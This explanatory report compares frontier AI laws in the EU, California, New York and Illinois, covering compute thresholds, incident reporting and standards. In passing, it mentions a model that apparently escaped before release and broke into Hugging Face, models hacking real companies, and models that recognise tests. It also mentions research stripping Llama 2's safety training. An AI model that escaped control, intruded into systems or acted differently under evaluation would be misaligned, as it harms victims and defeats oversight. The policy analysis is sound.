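The EU's AI Act appears to exclude a model's accidental escape before release, because Article 2 exempts work done before a model reaches the market. That exemption does not cover real-world testing, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accidental escape. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation centered on placing things on the market, and that experts have reached no clear consensus on models still in testing.

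The Commission takes a broader view, and told Soares that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks runs from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. Article 55 supports this by mentioning risks from a model's development. A duty to notify before training would also be odd if no other duty applied until release. The two readings are compatible for a model that eventually goes on sale, because its developer could have duties covering how it trained and tested the model even if the Commission had no reason to step in before the launch.

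The Commission's guidelines also treat everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model, so a company that has released one version can't easily claim that a more capable version it keeps on its own servers is outside the law. Under this reading, the law clearly covered the released model in the Hugging Face incident, and it may have covered the unreleased one if OpenAI had built it from the same run as a model already on the market.

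A model that a company trains separately and never sells is the hardest case. The Act's preamble says that the model duties should not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The next sentence says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A lawyer could argue from either sentence, and a preamble guides interpretation but does not create duties. An AI company that used such a model to write the code for its commercial products would probably be covered, because that use contributes to a service for others, but a company that used it only for research might not be.

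Even if the duties apply to a model that was never on the market, the Commission cannot use its strongest remedies, which involve withdrawing a model from the market. It could still demand information and impose a fine. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the offending model and moved to another. He wants regulators to specify what they could require to prevent the next incident, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer has fixed the problem.

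Signatories of the code have promised somewhat more than the Act clearly requires. They may not use a model, even internally, if they judge its risks unacceptable, and their model reports must describe any use of the model to develop or test other models. But those reports are due only at release. If Heron's developer kept the model in-house for a year and used it to automate its own research, the AI Office would have only the notification and the safety framework unless it asked for more.

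## What do California, New York and Illinois require?

In Europe, the AI Office can argue that a company's own risk thresholds are too lax to meet its legal duty to reduce systemic risk. The three US states with frontier AI laws impose no such duty. California's legislature tried to create one in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill. The veto led California, and later New York and Illinois, to pass laws based on disclosure instead.

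### SB 1047 and the veto

The vetoed bill, reproduced as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have required developers, before training a very large model, to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and build the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training run, the finished model and every modified copy under the developer's control. The duty would not have covered copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers, because the developer could not switch them off.

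Before releasing a model, or using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", which included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released or used the model. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's auditing rules.

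The bill's central requirement was that companies take reasonable care. Following a weak protocol, however faithfully, would not meet it. To judge whether a protocol was good enough, a court could compare it with those of companies that had built similarly powerful models. If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximum would have been $100 million for the first violation and $300 million for a later one.

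In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he thought regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted any law to be based on better evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing.

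Newsom then convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Senator Wiener's next bill, SB 53, put parts of that approach into law. An analysis for the California Legislature described the bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, noted that it drew heavily on the experts' report.

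SB 53 still identifies frontier models by the computing power used to train them, even though Newsom had criticised that feature most. Legislators instead dropped the duty of care, the ban on releasing dangerous models, the shutdown requirement, the audit and the board. Newsom's demand for evidence therefore explains the new law better than his objection to size thresholds does, since a disclosure law makes companies produce some evidence. Politics also mattered. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the controversy over SB 1047 had helped to move several states' bills towards transparency and away from liability.

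New York's legislators went through the same process with a single bill. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act they passed in June 2025 required developers to implement safeguards against unreasonable risk, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. That version set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (Willkie, 2025). Amendments then removed the safeguard duty, cut the maximum penalties by 90% and copied most of California's wording. New York also lost an audit clause after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

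Illinois legislators kept the audit requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Technology lobbyists fought the bill hard, without help from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI endorsed the three states' approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism" (MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*).

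### The three laws compared

The table below shows the duties of large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, under the statutes as amended. The statutes include the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
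|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Harm that counts as catastrophic | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Write, publish and follow one; review it yearly | Same, but describe it "in detail" | Same as California |
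| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Same as New York |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle the risk of critical incidents | None in the Act | For the same staff as in California |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
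| Who sues | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but the penalties in the table apply only to large ones. Even California's $1 million maximum is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to it.

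The reporting deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length, which widens the gap between them. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover a critical safety incident. Illinois gives them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred, so they gain less by investigating slowly. New York uses both the Illinois test and the developer's own determination that an incident has occurred.

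Whistleblower protection in California and Illinois covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees who notice a problem must rely on general employment law, as must everyone in New York. Both California and Illinois require an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates to the person who complained, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this as a way Illinois goes beyond California. Under California's statute, once employees show in court that speaking up contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless.

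New York's law has weaker protection for employees but a potentially stronger regulator. The new office can write rules, and it may consider requiring more information from developers, such as follow-up reports after an incident. Large developers pay its running costs. Before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, they must also file a statement that names their owners and a contact. Illinois has a similar requirement. This resembles a licence, but officials don't assess the model before accepting the statement, and the penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day.

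### A broken promise and a weak one

All three laws work in much the same way. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and the risks of using models internally. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well it follows the framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

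Suppose a large developer, Alder, builds a model that could give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. In its safety framework, Alder promises not to release such a model until two outside teams have tried and failed to get past its safeguards. A rival announces a launch, so Alder releases its model after only one team has finished, but claims in its published report that two did. California's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for breaking the framework and up to another $1 million for the false statement.

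In its framework, Birch promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards" for such a model. Its managers consider a filter, decide that it would annoy customers and release the model without one. They publish the test results accurately and explain their decision. It is hard to find a violation here, even though Birch's model is more dangerous than Alder's.

After paying its penalty, Alder has a reason to copy Birch's wording. The three laws allow this if Alder publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. They do not clearly require it to publish the change before releasing a model under the new terms. A company can also put its more ambitious promises in a separate policy. Anthropic, for example, published one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that goes further. If a company broke a voluntary promise, the attorney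 general would probably have to show that it had misled the public, which is harder than showing that it had departed from the framework required by law.

Birch would have been in a much weaker legal position under SB 1047, because it would have had to show that its protocol amounted to reasonable care, and a court could have compared that protocol with Alder's.

Publication still puts some pressure on Birch. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose facts and lets the public judge them. The comparison also shows a weakness, because investors read disclosures to protect their own money, while most of the people a biological attack would kill aren't Birch's customers and can't respond by refusing to buy. Birch's staff, journalists and legislators might still act on what they read. A court might too, because the three statutes leave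 other legal duties in place, and a family suing for negligence could cite a written decision to do without a filter.

### The first year in California

SB 53 is the only one of the three laws in force so far. An early dispute over it concerned the wording of a company's own safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cyber capability, and the group read the company's framework as requiring safeguards at that level against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI denied any violation. It called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. If a company can write an ambiguous promise and be the first to interpret it, the attorney general will find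 it difficult to prove a breach.

The Hugging Face break-in was a more serious test, but state officials decided that it was not reportable under SB 53, and the attorney general sued under older laws. SB 1047 defined reportable incidents more broadly. They included a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was hurt. This somewhat supports Wiener's belief that his first bill would have covered the break-in, although OpenAI could still have disputed how much the risk had increased.

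The public can't easily tell how many other incidents developers have reported, because California's public records law exempts these reports, along with developers' assessments of internal risks and complaints from protected employees. Under the AGORA copy of SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services will start reporting annually on 1 January 2027, but it will publish only anonymised, combined information. The attorney general must produce a similar report on whistleblowers. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. A lack of public cases could therefore mean either that developers have had little to report or that officials have dealt with reports privately.

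Some of this secrecy is sensible, but a summary that combines a few incidents at a handful of companies may have to be very vague to keep the companies anonymous. How much outsiders learn will depend on decisions that California's officials are still making. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that these decisions will affect AI governance well beyond the state. Cuéllar, who helped lead the governor's expert group, is a co-author.

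### Is transparency the right place to start?

In *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), a report for the centre-right American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey argues that mandated transparency suits a technology that changes faster than legislators can write prescriptive rules. Brookings, a more centrist think tank, similarly describes California's approach as starting with structured disclosure and building evidence for later regulation, without halting the development of a valuable technology.

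This argument is strong for tests and safeguards. If legislators had written a list of required tests in 2024, developers might now be spending time on obsolete ones while missing newer dangers. A company can revise its framework in weeks. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare companies, and a good practice at one developer can become the basis for a rule that applies to all of them. Requiring publication is arguably fairer too, because before SB 53 a developer that published nothing escaped the criticism that more open companies received for their shortcomings.

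Waiting for evidence has its own risks, however. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that if AI capabilities jump suddenly, waiting could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the harm. A law meant to gather evidence also has to cover the important events, and California's reporting rule did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. Legislators could fix this by broadening the definition of an incident, and the result would still be a transparency law. Developers also can't report incidents they haven't noticed, which would be harder to fix. A commentary in Fortune (2026) pointed out that nobody had detected two of the recent hacking incidents when they happened.

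Anthropic supported SB 53 but by June 2026 had concluded that transparency was no longer enough. It had earlier argued for disclosure because the dangers were uncertain, and that argument weakens as they become clearer. Models have already broken into real companies, so the argument is now weakest for cyberattacks. It remains stronger for loss of control, because developers still disagree about what a good test would look like. A legislature could reasonably require specific tests for cyberattacks while relying mainly on disclosure for loss of control.

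In its August blueprint for a federal law, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes that every covered developer's published framework meet minimum federal standards of adequacy, with independent checks on whether the company complies. Birch's framework would presumably fail such a test. But somebody would have to define "adequate" for models that do not exist yet, the difficulty that led Bailey to prefer transparency. A standard that barred only obvious evasions, such as a framework with no measurable threshold for biological weapons, would be fairly easy to write and slow to become outdated. One that specified how effective a filter must be would do more for safety but need frequent revision.

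The Illinois audit falls short of what ARI wants. The auditor will examine the developer's internal controls and judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its own framework. An auditor reviewing Birch in 2028 could recommend better procedures for following the framework, but the statute would give the auditor no grounds to fail the company for promising too little.

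## Which developers and models should the rules cover?

The Illinois auditors will examine only companies that the law covers. California, New York and the European Union decide which companies their laws cover mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic steps used to train a model. This test is convenient, but engineers keep learning to train equally capable models with less compute, so each year more of these models fall below a fixed threshold.

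### How to count training compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, each of the model's parameters takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a prediction costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. During training, the computer must also work out how to adjust the parameters, which costs about 4 FLOP more. Engineers therefore use a simple estimate:

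Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) FLOP, or about 10^26. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in this calculation. Training a model that has 2 trillion parameters but uses 250 billion for each token would take half as much compute on the same text.

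Reinforcement learning adds to the total because the model generates practice answers and is then trained on them. This takes about 8 FLOP per parameter for each token generated. If the 500-billion-parameter model generated 5 trillion tokens this way, it would use another 2 × 10^25 FLOP, bringing the total to about 1.2 × 10^26.

California's SB 53 counts the computation used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the definition reproduced by the California Department of Technology. A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by dividing the work into stages. The preamble to the EU AI Act also counts the computation a developer uses to generate synthetic training data.

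### Why legislators chose compute

A developer decides roughly how many parameters and tokens to use before training starts, so it can tell in advance whether a law will apply. Dangerous abilities, by contrast, may become apparent only after training. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, because companies usually keep their compute figures secret.

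A high compute threshold also exempts nearly everyone. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million and one of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million. Few universities or ordinary businesses would spend either sum on one training run.

Compute was also a reasonable guide to a model's ability when legislators adopted it, because models trained with more compute had become steadily better at predicting text. But neither 10^25 nor 10^26 operations marks a point at which models become dangerous.

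The choice of threshold greatly affects how many models a law covers. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. By that count, the EU's threshold for systemic risk covered about six times as many models as California's. CSIS inferred that the main duties in California's law, SB 53, would reach only xAI and OpenAI. That was probably too narrow, since Anthropic had published a framework to comply with the law. The discrepancy illustrates how little outsiders know about training compute.

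### How a fixed threshold ages

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. An equally capable model would be above both thresholds now, above only the European one next year, and below both the year after.

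Legislators could lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, but at this rate that would offset only about 15 months of progress. An earlier 2024 study led by Ho found slower progress, with the compute needed for a given level of performance halving about every eight months. At that rate, a tenfold cut would offset a little over two years of progress. In either case, a fixed threshold soon covers different capabilities from those legislators intended.

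As computing becomes cheaper, more companies can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold set there could also cover companies well behind the frontier. The law firm Orrick calls this "scope creep" in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). According to Phillips-Robins and Singer's *The State of State AI Law* (2025), critics of SB 1047 thought its threshold could catch routine development while missing smaller models that had become capable through more efficient training.

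California's current law has a rather weak way of keeping its definitions up to date. The Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly (2025) shows that an earlier draft let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power to address opposition. The California Legislature's vetoed *SB 1047* was also more flexible than the current law, since it would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model each year by regulation.

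### Claude models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan as adding that many had used "considerably less", and relays Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

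Under SB 53, anyone who has trained, or started to train, even one model using more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a large one if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Kaplan wrote "most" rather than "all", so Anthropic probably has at least one model above the compute threshold and remains a large frontier developer. One commenter on the LessWrong post guessed that Mythos and Fable are above it.

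Even for a frontier developer, the duties to publish a safety framework, report on new releases and disclose critical incidents apply only to frontier models. If a Claude model took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is below the threshold, Anthropic could release it without the report that SB 53 requires for a frontier model. If thieves stole its weights, Anthropic would not have to tell California. New York adopted the same threshold. Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway, but for those below the threshold it would again be doing so because it promised to, not because these laws require it.

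Repeated updates could bring such a model under the law. If its developer started with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and made three updates of 2 × 10^25 each, the third would take the total to 1.1 × 10^26. But a developer could instead train a new, smaller model on the answers of a larger one, a method called distillation. California's definition does not mention the computation that went into the larger model, so the smaller one would appear to be counted separately. A company efficient enough to keep every model below the threshold would have no duties under SB 53, however rich it was or dangerous its models were.

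Anthropic has called for a tenfold lower threshold since June. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks this would affect Anthropic more than most other developers because it trains more efficiently. If he is right, Anthropic is supporting a rule that would affect it more than most of its rivals, but he can't be sure because he hasn't seen their figures. According to the report, McCandlish also blames reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. He may be right, but OpenAI's incident might not have met California's definition of a critical safety incident anyway.

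### Testing for capability instead

Legislators could cover any model with dangerous abilities, however little compute was used to train it. EU law formally does this already, and uses compute only to presume that a model has such abilities. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. The Trump administration's voluntary framework already has one for hacking ability.

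If the law covered models based on their capabilities, a developer would have to test a model to find out whether the law required it to test the model. The answer would also come too late for some precautions, such as protecting the weights during training. Results depend on how hard the testers try and what tools they give the model, so a careless company could honestly report that its model was harmless. Models that recognise tests make this worse. A legislature could partly solve the timing problem by presuming that a developer's next model will be at least as capable as its last, but that wouldn't help with a company's first dangerous model.

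Another possible measure is pretraining loss, or how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. More efficient training methods produce a lower loss for the same compute, so they would not make a loss threshold outdated as they do a compute threshold. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based partly on loss and stop at each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss figures.

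Loss came up in a discussion of how to pace AI development, but it could also be used to decide which companies a law should cover. Kaplan points out that loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training but doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Developers would also have to measure loss on the same texts in the same way for their results to be comparable.

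### Covering companies and designating models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the rules should cover the large companies that develop the most powerful AI. They point out that a system's danger depends partly on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, which training compute does not measure. They also doubt that a regulator could easily keep a model-based definition up to date. A company-wide rule would also cover matters that belong to no single model, such as whether staff can steal weights.

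Revenue is a poor sign of danger, though it is easy to check. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. Spending is a better measure for such a company. New York's 2025 bill, before the governor's amendments, covered developers that had spent at least $100 million in total on training. Michigan's bill added a second condition, at least $5 million spent on a single model, which CSIS says was apparently written with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in mind. But spending thresholds become outdated as training gets cheaper, and accountants can disagree about which costs belong to a model.

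A law that selects companies by revenue or spending still needs a criterion for selecting models. If it covers Google, for example, it must identify which of Google's models need testing for help with biological weapons. Otherwise, Google would have to test even its spam filter. The two criteria are more useful together because legislators can set a lower compute threshold if a revenue or spending criterion keeps small companies out.

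Anthropic's proposal would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Because only AI revenue counts, the rules would exclude, for example, a supermarket chain that trains a model for its own use but does little research. The spending test covers well-funded labs that have no products yet. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

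A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, has the most elaborate combination of criteria. Its size criteria include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, and more than 500 employees working on AI. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), a company would also need to control an AI system above a capability threshold set by a new state commission. This combination would be hard to evade, but a company might need extensive legal advice to work out whether the law covered it.

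The argument for letting a regulator designate models individually is that any formula will miss some cases. The European Commission has this power and considers factors such as a model's size, its test results and how many people use it. A regulator can designate a new kind of model without waiting for legislation. But officials must first notice the model, and its developer can't plan for a decision officials haven't made yet. The power also needs clear criteria and a right of appeal, both of which were lacking when the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June.

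The table applies three of these approaches to four imaginary models, all equally dangerous.

| Developer and training compute | California's duties for large developers | EU duties for systemic risk | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion in AI revenue, 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same company, 6 × 10^25 FLOP | Not for this model | Yes | Yes |
| No revenue, $1.5 billion in research spending, 6 × 10^25 FLOP | No | Yes | Yes |
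| $30 million in revenue, 8 × 10^24 FLOP | No | Only if the Commission designates it | No |

The European approach covers the most here, but only if officials find the last model. The company behind that model is the hardest case for everyone. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings, which AGORA reproduces, that smaller developers or those behind the frontier might pose catastrophic risks in future, but left the problem for later legislation. At present, a small company probably reaches a dangerous capability some time after the largest developers do, so they may already have reported the danger. But a small company could also make a discovery of its own, without any such warning.

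### Compliance costs and small companies

The main reason to exempt small companies is to protect competition. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators added a revenue threshold to SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". They later raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

Good estimates of what frontier rules cost are scarce. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed regulations under President Biden's executive order. It expected them to cover at most 15 companies, and estimated that reporting would take those companies a combined total of about 5,000 hours a year. At $200 an hour, that is $1 million, a trivial sum for such companies. But this covers only the paperwork. Security, outside testing and delayed releases could cost far more.

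Company size matters because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. In 2021, the European Commission estimated costs for high-risk AI systems, which are covered by a different part of the AI Act. Meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth about €170,000, and checking compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500. A study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would need €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. If a frontier developer had to spend $5 million a year on compliance, that would be 0.025% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion, 1% for one earning $500 million, and 25% for one earning $20 million.

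The best evidence that such costs affect competition comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared investment in European and American technology start-ups before and after the law took effect. They found that European companies afterwards received fewer investments and less money than American ones, and that newer companies suffered most. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the regulation led about a third of them to leave, while launches of new apps fell by half.

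Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg examined which outside suppliers of technology, such as advertising and analytics tools, more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest ones, including Google, and market concentration rose by 17%. Most of this had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising.

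These studies are good evidence that a broad regulation can favour large companies. They are weaker evidence about frontier laws, because the GDPR applied to small businesses as well as large ones, while SB 53 puts its main duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue. The findings therefore support exempting small developers more than they support having no rules. The studies also measured the costs of privacy regulation without fully measuring its benefits, and some of the apps that disappeared may have been misusing people's data.

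Exemptions could create what Brookings calls a "regulatory cliff", where a company just below a threshold has a reason to stay there. Few companies would turn away customers to keep revenue at $499 million, but stopping a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP could do a company little harm, especially if a better algorithm made up for the lost compute. Legislators could reduce the incentive by phasing in duties, as California does to some extent by requiring basic reports from smaller frontier developers.

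California's Governor Newsom now seems to want broader coverage. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, which he published on 18 November 2026, recommends baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, with independent testing throughout training and deployment. If "all" includes a start-up with ten employees, the GDPR evidence becomes much more relevant. The state could avoid most of that problem by limiting the costly tests to capable models and requiring only simple precautions from everyone else.

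### Companies that modify open-weight models

A company can download an open-weight model and retrain it to behave differently for a tiny fraction of the original cost. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed the safety training from versions of Meta's Llama 2 model with one chip and less than $200. Compute thresholds are particularly bad at catching retraining on such a small scale.

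Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Retraining a 500-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of harmful answers would take about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1/400,000 of that threshold. California's definition would also leave out a company that did this. The modified model may still be a frontier model, but the company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP to train it.

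SB 1047 would have kept the original developer responsible for modified versions of its model unless someone else spent a large amount on the modification. thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* puts the threshold at $10 million and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, while CSIS gives the compute figure as 10^25. The rule would have avoided a gap in responsibility, but it would also have made open-weight developers answer for changes they could neither see nor stop, which might have discouraged them from publishing weights. Shifting every duty to the modifier would be no better, because a hospital that adapts a model to summarise patient notes can't run a national-security evaluation.

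Basing the modifier's duties on the effect of the change would be more sensible. A company that removes safeguards or adds dangerous knowledge could be required to assess the modified model before sharing it, however little compute it used, while the hospital would have no new duties. Legislators would still need to define which changes count, and the rule would mostly bind identifiable companies. It would do little about an anonymous user who uploads a modified model, so the original developer would still have to consider, before publishing the weights, how easily others could remove the model's safeguards.

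## Who writes the technical standards, and how do they gain legal force?

Once a law covers a model, someone has to decide which tests and safeguards are adequate. For most products, legislators leave such details to technical standards. Few such standards exist for frontier AI, and they don't resolve the hardest questions.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Legislators can copy industry practice into a statute. California did roughly this when it required large developers to write safety frameworks, which had begun as voluntary. A regulation can instead refer to a standard by name. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor owners to follow particular editions of an engineering society's code for pressure vessels. When the society revises its code, the old edition stays binding until the commission amends its rule.

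A legislature can also keep a standard optional but reward companies for following it. In the EU, a company that follows a recognised standard gets a presumption of conformity, so regulators must treat it as meeting the law unless they can prove otherwise. Texas's 2025 AI law offers weaker protection by giving a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

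Even without such a law, a court may treat a standard as evidence of reasonable care. Following the standard helps a defendant but doesn't guarantee winning the case, because a whole industry can be careless. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive forecasts, even though few owners supplied radios at the time.

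Customers and insurers can make a standard compulsory in practice. For instance, shops that accept payment cards must follow the card companies' security standard. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) suggests that the US government could use its buying power in this way, by buying AI only from developers that follow industry standards approved by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models.

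### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally set broad requirements and left the details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The AI Act uses this method for high-risk systems such as hiring tools. The Commission sent its first request for these standards in 2023, before legislators had adopted the Act, and replaced it in 2025. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects for them, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

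The request went to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has been drafting since 2021. Experts join it through their national body. The European Commission told an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials follow the committee's work as observers. They can warn that a draft doesn't fit the Act, but they have no vote and do not write the text. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

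One of the ten subjects is quality management, the procedures by which a company designs, documents and monitors its AI systems. An international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, already covered similar procedures, but the Commission judged it unsuitable. ISO standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about whether an organisation will meet its objectives, while the AI Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights, so a company could manage risks to its objectives well and still neglect risks to people.

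JTC 21 therefore wrote a new standard, EN 18286. It went out for public comment on 30 October 2025, and the national bodies' final vote closed on 11 June 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard in July, but it still had no special legal effect. Smith's *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* stresses that a harmonised standard does not create a presumption of conformity by itself. The Commission must first check it against the law and cite it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A member state or the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

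The whole process took more than three years, even though the standard covers company procedures and sets no limit on how dangerous an AI system may be.

### Late standards and the 2026 delay

EN 18286 was the first AI Act standard to be finished. Public comment on the logging standard was due to begin in February 2025, according to the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, but began in May 2026. The cybersecurity standard was more than eight months late at the same stage.

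To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC announced in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the public consultation went well, national bodies could skip the final vote, and the committee would save any comments for the next version. They aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, but the catalogue now lists publication dates of January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard and May 2027 for the logging standard.

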